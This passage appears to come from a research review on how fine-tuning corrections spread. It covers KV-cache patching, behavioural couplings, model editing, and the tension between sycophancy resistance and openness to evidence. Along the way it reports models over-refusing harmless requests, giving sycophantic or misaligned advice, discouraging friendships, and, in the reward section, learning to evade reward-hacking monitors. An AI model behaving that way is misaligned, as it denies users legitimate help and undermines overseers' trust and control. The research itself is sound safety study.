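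As a language model processes a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, in a key-value cache and uses them to compute the tokens that follow. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the caches of original and fine-tuned models to find which part of the process produces a learned behaviour. They trained three models, with up to 8 billion weights, on 12 tasks.

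An unmodified model given a fine-tuned model's cache answered in German or refused harmless requests, much as the fine-tuned model did. Fine-tuned models given the unmodified model's cache lost most of these habits. Sycophancy and misaligned advice also largely transferred with the cache, though often only if the swap included the prompt's last token or the reply itself. Skills such as extracting records or converting spelling to pronunciation mostly did not transfer, and depended more on the weights used to generate the reply.

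Loos and Eberle then swapped the cache one token at a time. Most of the change came from a few tokens in the system prompt and the formatting around each turn. These tokens had been identical in every training example, so fine-tuning may have attached the habits to them. A habit attached to them doesn't depend on the request, which could explain how refusal training once led a model to reject school maths problems. However, Loos and Eberle trained their models to refuse everything, while ordinary refusal training has to distinguish between requests and so may work differently. Loos and Eberle also used a light form of fine-tuning, and the models relied less on the cache after heavier training.

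The study doesn't test a remedy of its own, but it cites a method from Zhao's group that reduced unwanted spread by penalising changes to the keys and values at formatting tokens. Another option is to run a fine-tuned model with the original model's cache for the prompt. Loos and Eberle warn that this can also remove safety behaviour the developer wants to keep.

### Behaviours that earlier documents tie together

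Two situations can also share features unrelated to the system prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment from narrow training spreads most to prompts whose activations in the original model are close to those of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) adds that a KL penalty can force a model to learn narrow misalignment, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable.

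In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such a link deliberately. They invented three characters, each with two behaviours. One, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. For each character, they trained a model on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 articles, stories and other documents describing both behaviours. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one behaviour, which for Ducky was the harmless style of explanation.

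After both stages, the other behaviour appeared in 23–93% of replies to questions designed to reveal it, depending on the character and the model. It never appeared after either stage alone. One model began urging users to let their friendships drift away after a second stage that trained it only to explain science like a rubber duck and never mentioned friendship.

The link was fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a behaviour from the documents, such as a love of owls, the linked behaviour appeared in 49–93% of replies. It appeared in at most 10% when they trained the model on a similar behaviour that the documents did not describe, such as a love of eagles. But the model may have learned some of this specificity from the documents. The instructions for writing the documents about the owl-loving character, who also loves acacia trees, stated that anyone who prefers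 another animal also prefers another tree.

Links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then made the model recommend whisky in 64% of replies. No document had mentioned the style and whisky together, so a developer could not trace this behavior to any single document.

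A correction can therefore have a side effect that its training data do not explain, and tests before the correction may show no sign of it. Prompting the model can check for the side effect with less compute than trial fine-tuning. When system prompts called for the first behaviour, the second appeared in 45–56% of replies. Hahm and colleagues could also prevent the side effect by training the model against the second behaviour beforehand, but only because they knew what it was. They have not shown how often ordinary training data create such links, since few characters in those data appear in a thousand documents written to the same brief.

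### Fixes that help only on the test

Researchers were correcting models with small sets of examples well before chatbots. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) studied challenge datasets, which collect the kinds of example that a model gets wrong. They took models, most of which judged whether one sentence follows from another, and fine-tuned them on a few of these examples. They then retested the models on both the challenge dataset and the original task.

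The results fell into three groups. Some models had been misled by irrelevant words such as "and true is true" at the end of a sentence. One of them closed over 90% of the gap after training on 100 examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of its original training set, and stayed good at the original task. Training on misspelled sentences neither helped nor harmed the models. Training on sentences about quantities closed the whole gap but made the models substantially worse at the original task.

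The models in the last group had probably not learned arithmetic. About 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct answer, so a few rules about wording were enough to score over 80%. Liu and colleagues warn that if nearly all the challenge examples have one answer, a model will learn to give that answer every time. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar problem in models that judge whether a statement follows from a table. Training on 100–300 altered examples improved results on such examples but worsened them on the original tests.

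Test suites that cover many behaviours have the same problem. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained hate speech detectors on a suite with 29 kinds of test in 11 broader classes. The detectors improved on kinds of test left out of training if the training included other tests from the same class. They did not improve on classes left out of training, and they became worse at classifying ordinary tweets.

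In a larger study, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), they compared training on a suite alone with training on the suite and ordinary data together. These are the scores on ordinary test data:

| Training data | Sentiment | Matching questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 91.7% | 91.3% | 84.6% |
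| Ordinary data, then the suite alone | 82.3% | 89.4% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary data and the suite together | 91.3% | 91.9% | 85.5% |

Mixing in ordinary data prevented the collapse in reading comprehension, as did some other methods, including updating only the model's final layer. The collapse was therefore not an inevitable result of training on the suite. But even with mixing, the improvement did not extend to classes of test left out of training. On a measure that combines ordinary questions with the suite, the mixed model scored 91 when training had covered the same classes of test and 64 when it had not. A model that had never seen the suite scored 68.

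Like this older work, the over-refusal remedies of 2025 and 2026 train on small sets of difficult prompts. They also tend to work best on familiar tests, as FalseReject did on its own test prompts. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that giving reasons for a correction may help it spread where it should.

### Many patches in a row

Model editing is an even narrower kind of correction. An editor changes a single fact, such as who holds an office, by making a small, calculated change to a few of the model's weights. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli made up to 1,000 such edits in a row to the same model. With ROME, a popular method, each edit also slightly disturbed unrelated facts, and the model slowly lost earlier edits and general ability. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, a single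 edit disabled the model. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

Newer work suggests that the damage comes less from the number of edits than from making them one at a time. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers had been training a model on each fact until it learned it, then moving on to the next. Switching to ordinary fine-tuning, which passes through the whole shuffled set several times, raised one method's success rate on the same 1,000 facts with Llama-3-8B from 3.8% to 90.5%, and another's from 75.3% to 99.7%. Averaging over small batches also protected general ability. When Yang and colleagues also chose carefully which weights to train, they made 100,000 edits without losing general ability.

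Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain why the order matters for editors that calculate the weight change directly. Such an editor treats a weight matrix $W_0$ as a table that turns keys, which represent subjects, into values, which represent facts about them. It looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \lambda_2\,\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2,$$

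where $K$ and $V$ hold the new facts and $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold old ones that should stay the same. If the editor solves this separately for each fact and adds up the changes, their total size can grow in proportion to the number of edits, $t$. If it also protects earlier edits, each new change is smaller and the total grows at most like $1 + \ln t$. If it solves for all the facts together, the total stays below a fixed limit. For 10,000 edits, these bounds are in the ratio of 10,000 to about 10 to 1, ignoring constants that differ between them.

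Liu and colleagues also show how to update the joint solution as each new fact arrives. In one of their comparisons, the usual one-by-one editors failed after about 2,000 edits. With the new method, Qwen3-8B gave the edited answer 91% of the time after 10,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But on one of the two datasets, its score for keeping unrelated answers unchanged was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. A model can therefore keep its general ability while many of its other answers change. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect the directions in the weights that general ability depends on most, which allowed up to 20,000 edits.

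Successive edits can also do damage that the usual tests don't detect. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, tested whether a model gave its remembered answer or the one in a supplied document, using facts that nobody had edited. A thousand gentle edits left Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score unchanged but made it much worse at judging which documents to believe. Its accuracy when answering from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents fell from 59% to 47%. Random weight changes of the same size did about a twentieth as much harm to its judgement. One editing method made the model keep to its remembered answers more often, while another made it accept documents more readily.

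The problem also occurs in vision-language models and with general fine-tuning methods. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply within 50 successive edits. By 250 edits, it was almost zero in the Qwen3-VL models for two fine-tuning methods, including direct preference optimisation, which developers also use to correct behaviour.

These results support the limited claim that frequent correction is harmful when each correction is a separate update to the model. The same 1,000 facts did far less damage when the model learned them together. The evidence concerns facts, though, and a thousand unrelated facts may interfere with one another more than a thousand refusals would. Chatbot developers also seldom make a separate update for each correction. OpenAI, for example, combined many changes into each of its few major updates to GPT-4o.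 A developer who ran a small training job for every new complaint would come closer to the conditions in which editing fails. The developer could avoid those conditions by collecting the complaints and training on them together, along with earlier corrections and ordinary data.

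## Whether resisting pressure costs a model its openness to evidence

Training a model to keep correct answers under pressure may also make it keep wrong ones when users present evidence against them. Since 2024, several teams have measured both resistance to pressure and openness to evidence in the same models, and they disagree about whether a developer can improve one without harming the other.

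### Stubbornness and discernment

Written as formulas, the two rates that Ma and colleagues measure are:

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{\text{right answers dropped under pressure}}{\text{all right answers}}, \qquad \text{update rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{all wrong answers}}.$$

A model's rate of reversals (right to wrong) and its rate of updates (wrong to right) are each easy to improve alone. A model that never changes its answer scores 0% on both, and one that accepts every objection scores 100% on both. Some tests measure only one of these rates. For example, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on changes from right to wrong, because a change from wrong to right isn't clearly an error. That avoids penalising valid corrections, but a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

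A simple model from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, shows what is at stake. Suppose every objection pushes a language model towards changing its answer by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Pressure pushes by 0 on average and evidence by $d$. The model changes its answer when the push exceeds a threshold $t$, so

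$$\text{reversal rate} = \Phi(-t), \qquad \text{update rate} = \Phi(d-t),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| Threshold, $t$ | Reversals | Updates if $d=1$ | Updates if $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 69% |

Training that only raises the threshold for changing an answer makes the model more stubborn, so it always misses some updates it would otherwise have made. The model can reverse its answers less often without losing those updates if training raises $d$, its ability to tell evidence from pressure. The dispute is therefore about whether training can raise $d$.

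Solving the formulas for $d$ gives $\Phi^{-1}(\text{update rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{reversal rate})$. The studies don't report $d$, but it can be calculated from their rates. $d$ is only a rough guide, because models usually get the harder questions wrong and may be more likely to change those answers for any reason.

### Training against pressure, for updating, or for both

Ma and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), little-known people and places (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and algebra (AQuA). The user applied pressure by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether the model was sure. The evidence was a reference note supporting the right answer.

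Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B dropped 71% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones after seeing the note. Qwen3-8B dropped only 17% and corrected 54%. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, update rates fell by 7 to 15 percentage points, so the models responded to the note's apparent source as well as its content.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train each model against pressure, for updating, or on both sets of examples together. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changes in percentage points were as follows, with reversals first and updates second:

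| Questions | Trained against pressure | Trained for updating | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 / +0.1 | +20.7 / +7.8 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 / +9.6 | −26.4 / +11.5 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 / −53.7 | +4.2 / −12.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.7 / +15.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

The worst overcorrection was on EX-FEVER, where training against pressure cut reversals by 32.9 points but also cut updates by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the note was presented as the user's own claim. On PopQA, the same training reduced reversals and increased updates. If the test questions started from about the same rates as the training questions, $d$ fell from about −0.5 to −0.9 on EX-FEVER and rose from 0.2 to 1.7 on PopQA.

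The format of the questions may explain part of this difference. Each EX-FEVER question has only two possible answers, so a model that flips at every objection will correct all its mistakes without reading the note. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B dropped 91% of its right answers on EX-FEVER, which suggests that many of its updates were reflexive too. On PopQA, the model has to name the right answer, which it can't do just by abandoning its first one.

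Llama-3.1-8B received 336 preference pairs when trained only against pressure and 1,211 when trained on both sets. With 3.6 times as many corrections, it still reversed its answers much less often on EX-FEVER than before training, and it no longer lost its ability to update. The added examples showed the model when to change an answer, much as harmless look-alikes in refusal training show a model when to comply.

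Training on both sets still left some trade-off on one of the four datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, two for Llama-3.2-3B and three for Qwen3-8B. Some of these trade-offs are tiny. For example, Ma and colleagues count Gemma on EX-FEVER because one of the two measures of updating fell by 0.5 points, while reversals fell by 15.4 points. The combined sets also had 2.3 to 4.2 times as many updating pairs as pressure pairs for the Llama and Gemma models.

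Training against pressure reduced reversals in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 it harmed at least one measure of updating. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone had similar results, reducing reversals in 13 combinations and harming updating in nine of those. The four combinations in which training against pressure failed to reduce reversals all involved Qwen3-8B, which reversed more often on every dataset, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, although it was trained on 1,006 pairs, more than any other model. Its low number of reversals before training doesn't explain the increase.

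To look for a cause inside the models, Ma and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to the models' responses to pressure and to evidence on TruthfulQA. The two top-50 lists shared 32 to 45 neurons, when chance would produce almost no overlap. They also compared the average change in activations after pressure with the change after evidence. The two changes pointed in similar directions in every model and dataset, with cosines from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction.

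This shared mechanism could explain why training one behaviour so often changes the other. However, the researchers measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so some of the similarity may come only from the user having replied. When they removed the shared part of the directions before using them to steer the models, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing reversals rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, though most of the gains were small.

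### Deferring to users and to experts

If the two behaviours share a mechanism, sycophancy may be just one case of a model taking in new information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this by keeping a claim the same and changing its source. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge. They added a sentence to each question supporting a plausible wrong answer, and attributed that sentence to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, a lookup tool or another source.

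The models followed credible sources more often than they followed the user, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. Whether a model expected the user or only a private grader to see its answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts comes less from seeking approval than from failing to weigh a user's claim properly. This is compatible with the reward view, since a biased reward could have taught the models to give that claim too much weight.

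They then compared how often each model adopted an answer from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the answer it was then given was right. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's answers and 27% of the source's, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic, but it was also much less likely to accept a correction from the trustworthy source. If we treat the user's claims as pressure and the source's as evidence, $d$ is about 0.2 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for Sonnet 5, so Opus 5's lower sycophancy seems to reflect a high threshold for changing its answer more than better discernment.

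Simple remedies for deference to users also reduced deference to reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues tried system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and, in two open-weight models, steered the activations. The two reductions were strongly correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones.

Researchers set 1,000 weights to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5-7B, which have billions of weights each. They chose weights that they estimated supported sycophantic answers but weren't important for ordinary ones. Llama then gave in to the user on 38% of new questions instead of 57%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. But it also responded less to reliable sources, even when they were right. Correct claims from these sources now raised the log-odds of the right answer by 2.9 on average, down from 6.1.

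When the researchers repeated the selection using examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same as before. When they used new examples of sycophancy instead, the overlap was 70–85%. Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, but far from all of them.

This is the best evidence that the trade-off exists in frontier models, but the test gave them little chance to avoid it. The reliable source asserted an answer without giving reasons, and the prompts required the models to return only the letter of their choice. A model in this position can't examine the evidence or work through the question in its reply, so it can only decide how far to trust the speaker.

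The trade-off may also be limited to questions of fact. Setting the weights to zero had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on validation of users' personal views. Developers might therefore be able to reduce flattery without making a model less open to evidence. The GPT-4o rollback doesn't test this, because OpenAI responded to that model's flattery by restoring the previous version.

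### Room to reason

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, varied how much a model could write after a user challenged its first answer and before it gave a final one. He tested three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2-7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After each first answer, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

| Model and questions | Limit in tokens | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy | $d$ |
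|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points | 0.2 |
| | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points | 0.3 |
| | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points | 1.0 |
| | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points | 1.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points | 0.4 |
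| | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points | 0.4 |

With more room, the Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes, while the share of right answers they dropped changed much less. Random switching can't explain this, because a model that dropped every wrong answer and chose at random among the other three options would correct only 33% of its mistakes, and would lose all its right answers if it treated them the same way.

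Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $a$ is its first accuracy, $k$ the share of right answers dropped and $c$ the share of wrong answers corrected, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

which is positive when $a < c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the break-even point is 76%, well above its first accuracy of 66%. A model that is right 95% of the time has much more to lose. If it corrected 43% of its mistakes, it could drop no more than about 2.3% of its right answers before challenges started to do harm.

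Lee also trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to distinguish the wrong answers they would keep from those they would correct. He then applied it to their right answers. When replies were short, it helped predict which of these the models would drop. This suggests that a single readiness to change underlay both behaviours. When the models had room to finish reasoning, adding the classifier did not improve predictions based on their initial confidence.

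Steering showed the same link between resisting pressure and making fewer corrections. The rate at which Qwen3-4B abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but its correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee ran this test without letting the model reason, so it's still unclear whether steering would do less harm when the model writes full replies.

His design probably overstates how much the challenge itself helps. The models gave their first answers with no written reasoning, so the long reply was their first chance to think the question through. Some of them might have found the same mistakes without a challenge. The user also supplied no evidence, so the models were correcting themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model with room to reason would assess a reference note.

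This result is harder to compare with that of Shapira and colleagues because their users stated an opinion, while Lee's only objected. Huang and Zhang (2026) compared the two kinds of pressure in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, using 240 moral dilemmas and frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also ran each conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the rate at which the model changed its answer anyway.

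Across ten models, susceptibility to a stated opinion was essentially unrelated to susceptibility to a bare challenge (a correlation of −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. A developer who trains against one kind of pressure therefore can't assume the model will resist the other.

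Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where the right answer is known. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. This fits Lee's finding that reasoning matters, and it suggests that frontier models differ in whether they reconsider a problem when pressed.

### What one-sided training teaches

Training data can also teach a model to change its answer. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions, generated several possible replies at each turn, and preferred the replies that led to more right answers later in the debate. From these preferences they built one set of examples of resisting a wrong argument, one of accepting a right argument, and one with equal shares of both.

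They tested the trained models on new debates, half of which pushed a right answer towards a wrong one and half the reverse:

| Model | Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27% | 59% | −0.4 |
| | Accepting only | 28% | 57% | −0.4 |
| | Resisting only | 55% | 19% | −0.7 |
| | Balanced | 62% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 55% | 62% | 0.4 |
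| | Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 0.2 |
| | Resisting only | 51% | 14% | −1.1 |
| | Balanced | 80% | 69% | 1.3 |

A negative $d$ means the model gave up right answers more readily than it corrected wrong ones. Training only on resistance lowered $d$ in both models, so it did worse than simply raising the threshold. Balanced training raised $d$ by about 0.9 in each. Over-refusal follows the same pattern.

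Training on examples of accepting corrections had little effect on the smaller model's reversals but clearly harmed the larger model. On a separate test in which an opponent argued for false claims, the 70B model adopted 61% of them before training, 86% after training only to accept, 15% after training only to resist and 23% after balanced training. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect on TruthfulQA, where training Llama-3.1-8B only to update raised its reversal rate by 20.7 points. Training on corrections can therefore make a model more prone to reversals even when every example shows a change to the right answer.

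A test that measured only reversals would have missed the damage from training the model only to resist pressure. Before this training, the 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% when a user asked whether it was sure. Afterward, the question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but accuracy before the question was already down to 44%, partly because some training runs had taught the model to refuse to answer. With balanced training, accuracy was 73% both before and after the question.

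But balanced training didn't necessarily teach the model to assess arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict whether the trained 8B model would switch answers with 96% accuracy from just the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded didn't significantly improve the prediction. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it gave the higher probability. That works for half-remembered trivia, but it could fail when a user has good evidence for something surprising.

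Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended the approach to academic and safety questions. Their training examples covered three rounds of persuasion, and their balanced set combined examples of resisting misleading arguments with examples of accepting correct ones. Balanced training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy after misleading persuasion on the safety questions from 4% to 77%. They report that it improved both resistance to misinformation and openness to corrections, while training only to resist did not improve both.

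Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, trained models to reason before answering instead of supplying balanced examples. Their method, SMART, searches through many possible lines of reasoning and gives each step a score for how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the right answer. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores along with one for the final answer. The researchers checked for overcorrection on 1,000 questions that the model had first got wrong, with a user who tentatively suggested the right answer. The table shows how often each model accepted it:

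| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on disagreeing with wrong users | 35% | 27% | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning, score for the final answer only | 48% | 36% | 50% |
| SMART | 72% | 65% | 80% |
| No training, prompt to think step by step | 75% | 61% | 73% |

SMART also resisted pressure best. When a user challenged Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy was 13% without training, 45% after training with a score only for the final answer, and 60% after training with SMART. So the method with denser feedback, a score for every step, overcorrected less. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback density, because SMART's search also gave the model different reasoning to learn from.

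It's debatable whether this test measures openness to evidence. The user offered no reasons and admitted being unsure, so the message differed from ordinary pressure only in being correct. The model could tell the two apart only if it recognised the right answer. Beigi and colleagues treat rejection as overcorrection, but Shapira and colleagues would judge a response by the support available at the time. By that standard, a model may reasonably reject an unsupported suggestion that turns out to be true.

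### Whether the trade-off is inherent

If a model can't distinguish good reasons from bad ones, it can only change its answers more or less often, so resisting pressure makes it less responsive to evidence. But several of these experiments improved models' ability to make that distinction, so the trade-off doesn't seem to be inherent.

Model size and balanced data both helped, by similar amounts. In the debates of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, moving from the 8B to the 70B model raised $d$ by about 0.8, with or without balanced training. Balanced training raised it by about 0.9 in either model. The tests by Tan and colleagues also suggest that size helps. Before any special training, $d$ was about 1.0 for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 for the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion weights. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 distinguished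 little between users and experts when it could reply only with a letter.

Even if a model handles pressure and evidence through shared mechanisms, it may still be possible to control the two separately. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked each model to quote the parts of a prompt that were pressure and the parts that were relevant information. Without changing any weights, they then made the model pay less attention to the pressure and more to the information when it answered. In one test, the user backed one wrong answer while a passage supported a different answer. The method raised the share of cases in which Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage from 44% to 58%, and lowered the share in which it followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%.

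Across five models, the method reduced deference to the user by an average of 19 points more than the strongest rival method, and it also increased use of the passage. When He and colleagues applied it to randomly chosen words instead, most of the benefit disappeared. The models can evidently distinguish pressure from information, even if their answers don't normally reflect the difference. But the conflicting passages were false by design and the scoring rewarded models for following them, so the test measures whether a model uses a document, not whether it should trust that document.

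Some conflict will remain when users make claims without supporting them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and users who object are right 80% of the time. A model that is 60% sure of its answer should switch, because the odds are 4 to 1.5 in the user's favour. A model that is 95% sure should keep its answer, because the odds are 19 to 4 in its own favour. Even a model that reasons perfectly this way will drop some right answers and reject some true claims. How often it makes each mistake depends on how reliable it assumes its users are. Developers can influence that assumption, but they can't know how reliable the user is in any particular conversation.

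A model can check evidence, so a developer has much more room to improve both its resistance to misleading claims and its openness to sound ones. The most useful missing experiment would be to train a frontier model on balanced examples, let it reason at length, and test it with both sound and misleading documents. The studies that found the strongest trade-offs each used small models, single-letter replies or one-sided training.

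## Whether sparser or faded feedback works better for models

If frequent feedback makes a fix spread too far, developers should give less of it, or give it early and then withdraw it. Researchers have tested several versions of this advice on models since 2025. Nearly all the tests measured performance on tasks such as maths or trip planning, and very few measured over-refusal or reversals. One exception is Beigi and colleagues' work on SMART, in which models scored on every reasoning step were more likely to accept a correct suggestion than models scored only on the final answer.

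### Scores for each step or for the whole reply

Suppose a model answers a question about medication in ten sentences. Nine are useful, one is a needless warning, and the reward model gives the reply a high score. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which sentences led to the high score. Zhang (2025) explains in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that ordinary RLHF makes this hard because the reward model scores a reply only when it is complete.

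Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that a single final score makes training unstable. Reinforcement learning changes the weights $\theta$ roughly in proportion to

$$\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}), \qquad A_t \approx R - V_t,$$

where $R$ is the score of the whole reply and $V_t$ is an estimate, made at token $t$, of the score to expect. If the estimates are small compared with $R$, then $A_t$ has the same sign for most tokens. A high score makes the needless warning more likely along with everything else, and a low score would make the nine useful sentences less likely. Chen, Zhu and colleagues think that a few patterns with a large influence on the reward model can then dominate training, which increases the risk of over-optimisation.

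These errors tend to cancel out, because the warning will appear in low-scoring replies as well as high-scoring ones, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose the warning lowers a reply's score by 0.2, and other differences between replies give their scores a standard deviation of 1. Estimating the warning's effect to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 200 replies with the warning and 200 without. An accurate score for the warning itself would reveal the problem in one reply. But finer scores speed up learning even when they are wrong, so a sentence scorer that slightly favoured warnings would teach the model to add them just as quickly.

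Chen, Zhu and colleagues delete words from each sentence and measure how much the reward model's score changes. They use these changes to divide the total score among the sentences, and then among the tokens in each sentence. They trained Gemma-2-9B this way and compared its replies with those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Gemma-2-9B's replies won about 53% of comparisons and lost 36.5%.

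The finer scores also moved the model further from where it started. Late in training, the KL distance was smallest with one score per reply, followed by sentence scores, token scores and the full method, although a summary of repeated runs seems to reverse the last two. This is consistent with the frequency view, which predicts that denser scores change a model more. But the reward rose in the same order, and KL distance doesn't show whether the model changed in cases where it should have stayed the same.

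Even Chen, Zhu and colleagues don't recommend the finest possible scores. People judge whole replies, so dividing their judgement among single words can teach the model false things about those words because of noise in the reward model. Token-level scores were more likely than sentence-level scores to make training unstable early on, and they sometimes made it collapse at high learning rates.

Models can also learn to game step scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used monitors to stop a model from cheating on coding problems. They found that monitors suppressed cheating better when they gave the model more to learn from, but the model also learned to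 evade those monitors more often. In Zhang's robotics example, a simulated robot earns reward for reducing its straight-line distance to a goal, which can misrepresent its progress because there is rarely a straight path. Language models have a similar problem when a reward model trained on complete replies scores half-finished ones. As a compromise, *RSPO* (2026) uses step scores to find promising attempts but only the final result to decide what the model learns from them.

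Dense scores usually helped in tests on long tasks. *FLARE* (2026) trained coding agents with and without step scores, using the same starting model, data and training settings, and the step scores improved results on all four benchmarks. However, the method combined each attempt's step scores into one number before updating the model, so the improvement came from a more informative total rather than from crediting individual steps.

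Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model won medals on 22.7% of tasks after training with rewards for partial progress, and on 18.2% after training with a sparse reward. These percentages are consistent with a test of 22 tasks, in which case the difference is a single task. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) gave models partial credit for putting a document's pieces in nearly the right order. For a Qwen model, this worked much better than an all-or-nothing reward, but it made little difference for a Llama model.

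### Partial credit and its side effects

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, also looked for side effects outside the trained task. They trained Qwen2.5 models to plan trips within a budget and other constraints, and then tested them on factual questions that had nothing to do with travel. All their rewards scored only the finished plan. A dense reward here is one that gives partial credit, as opposed to one that scores each step. They kept the training data and starting models the same, and compared four rewards:

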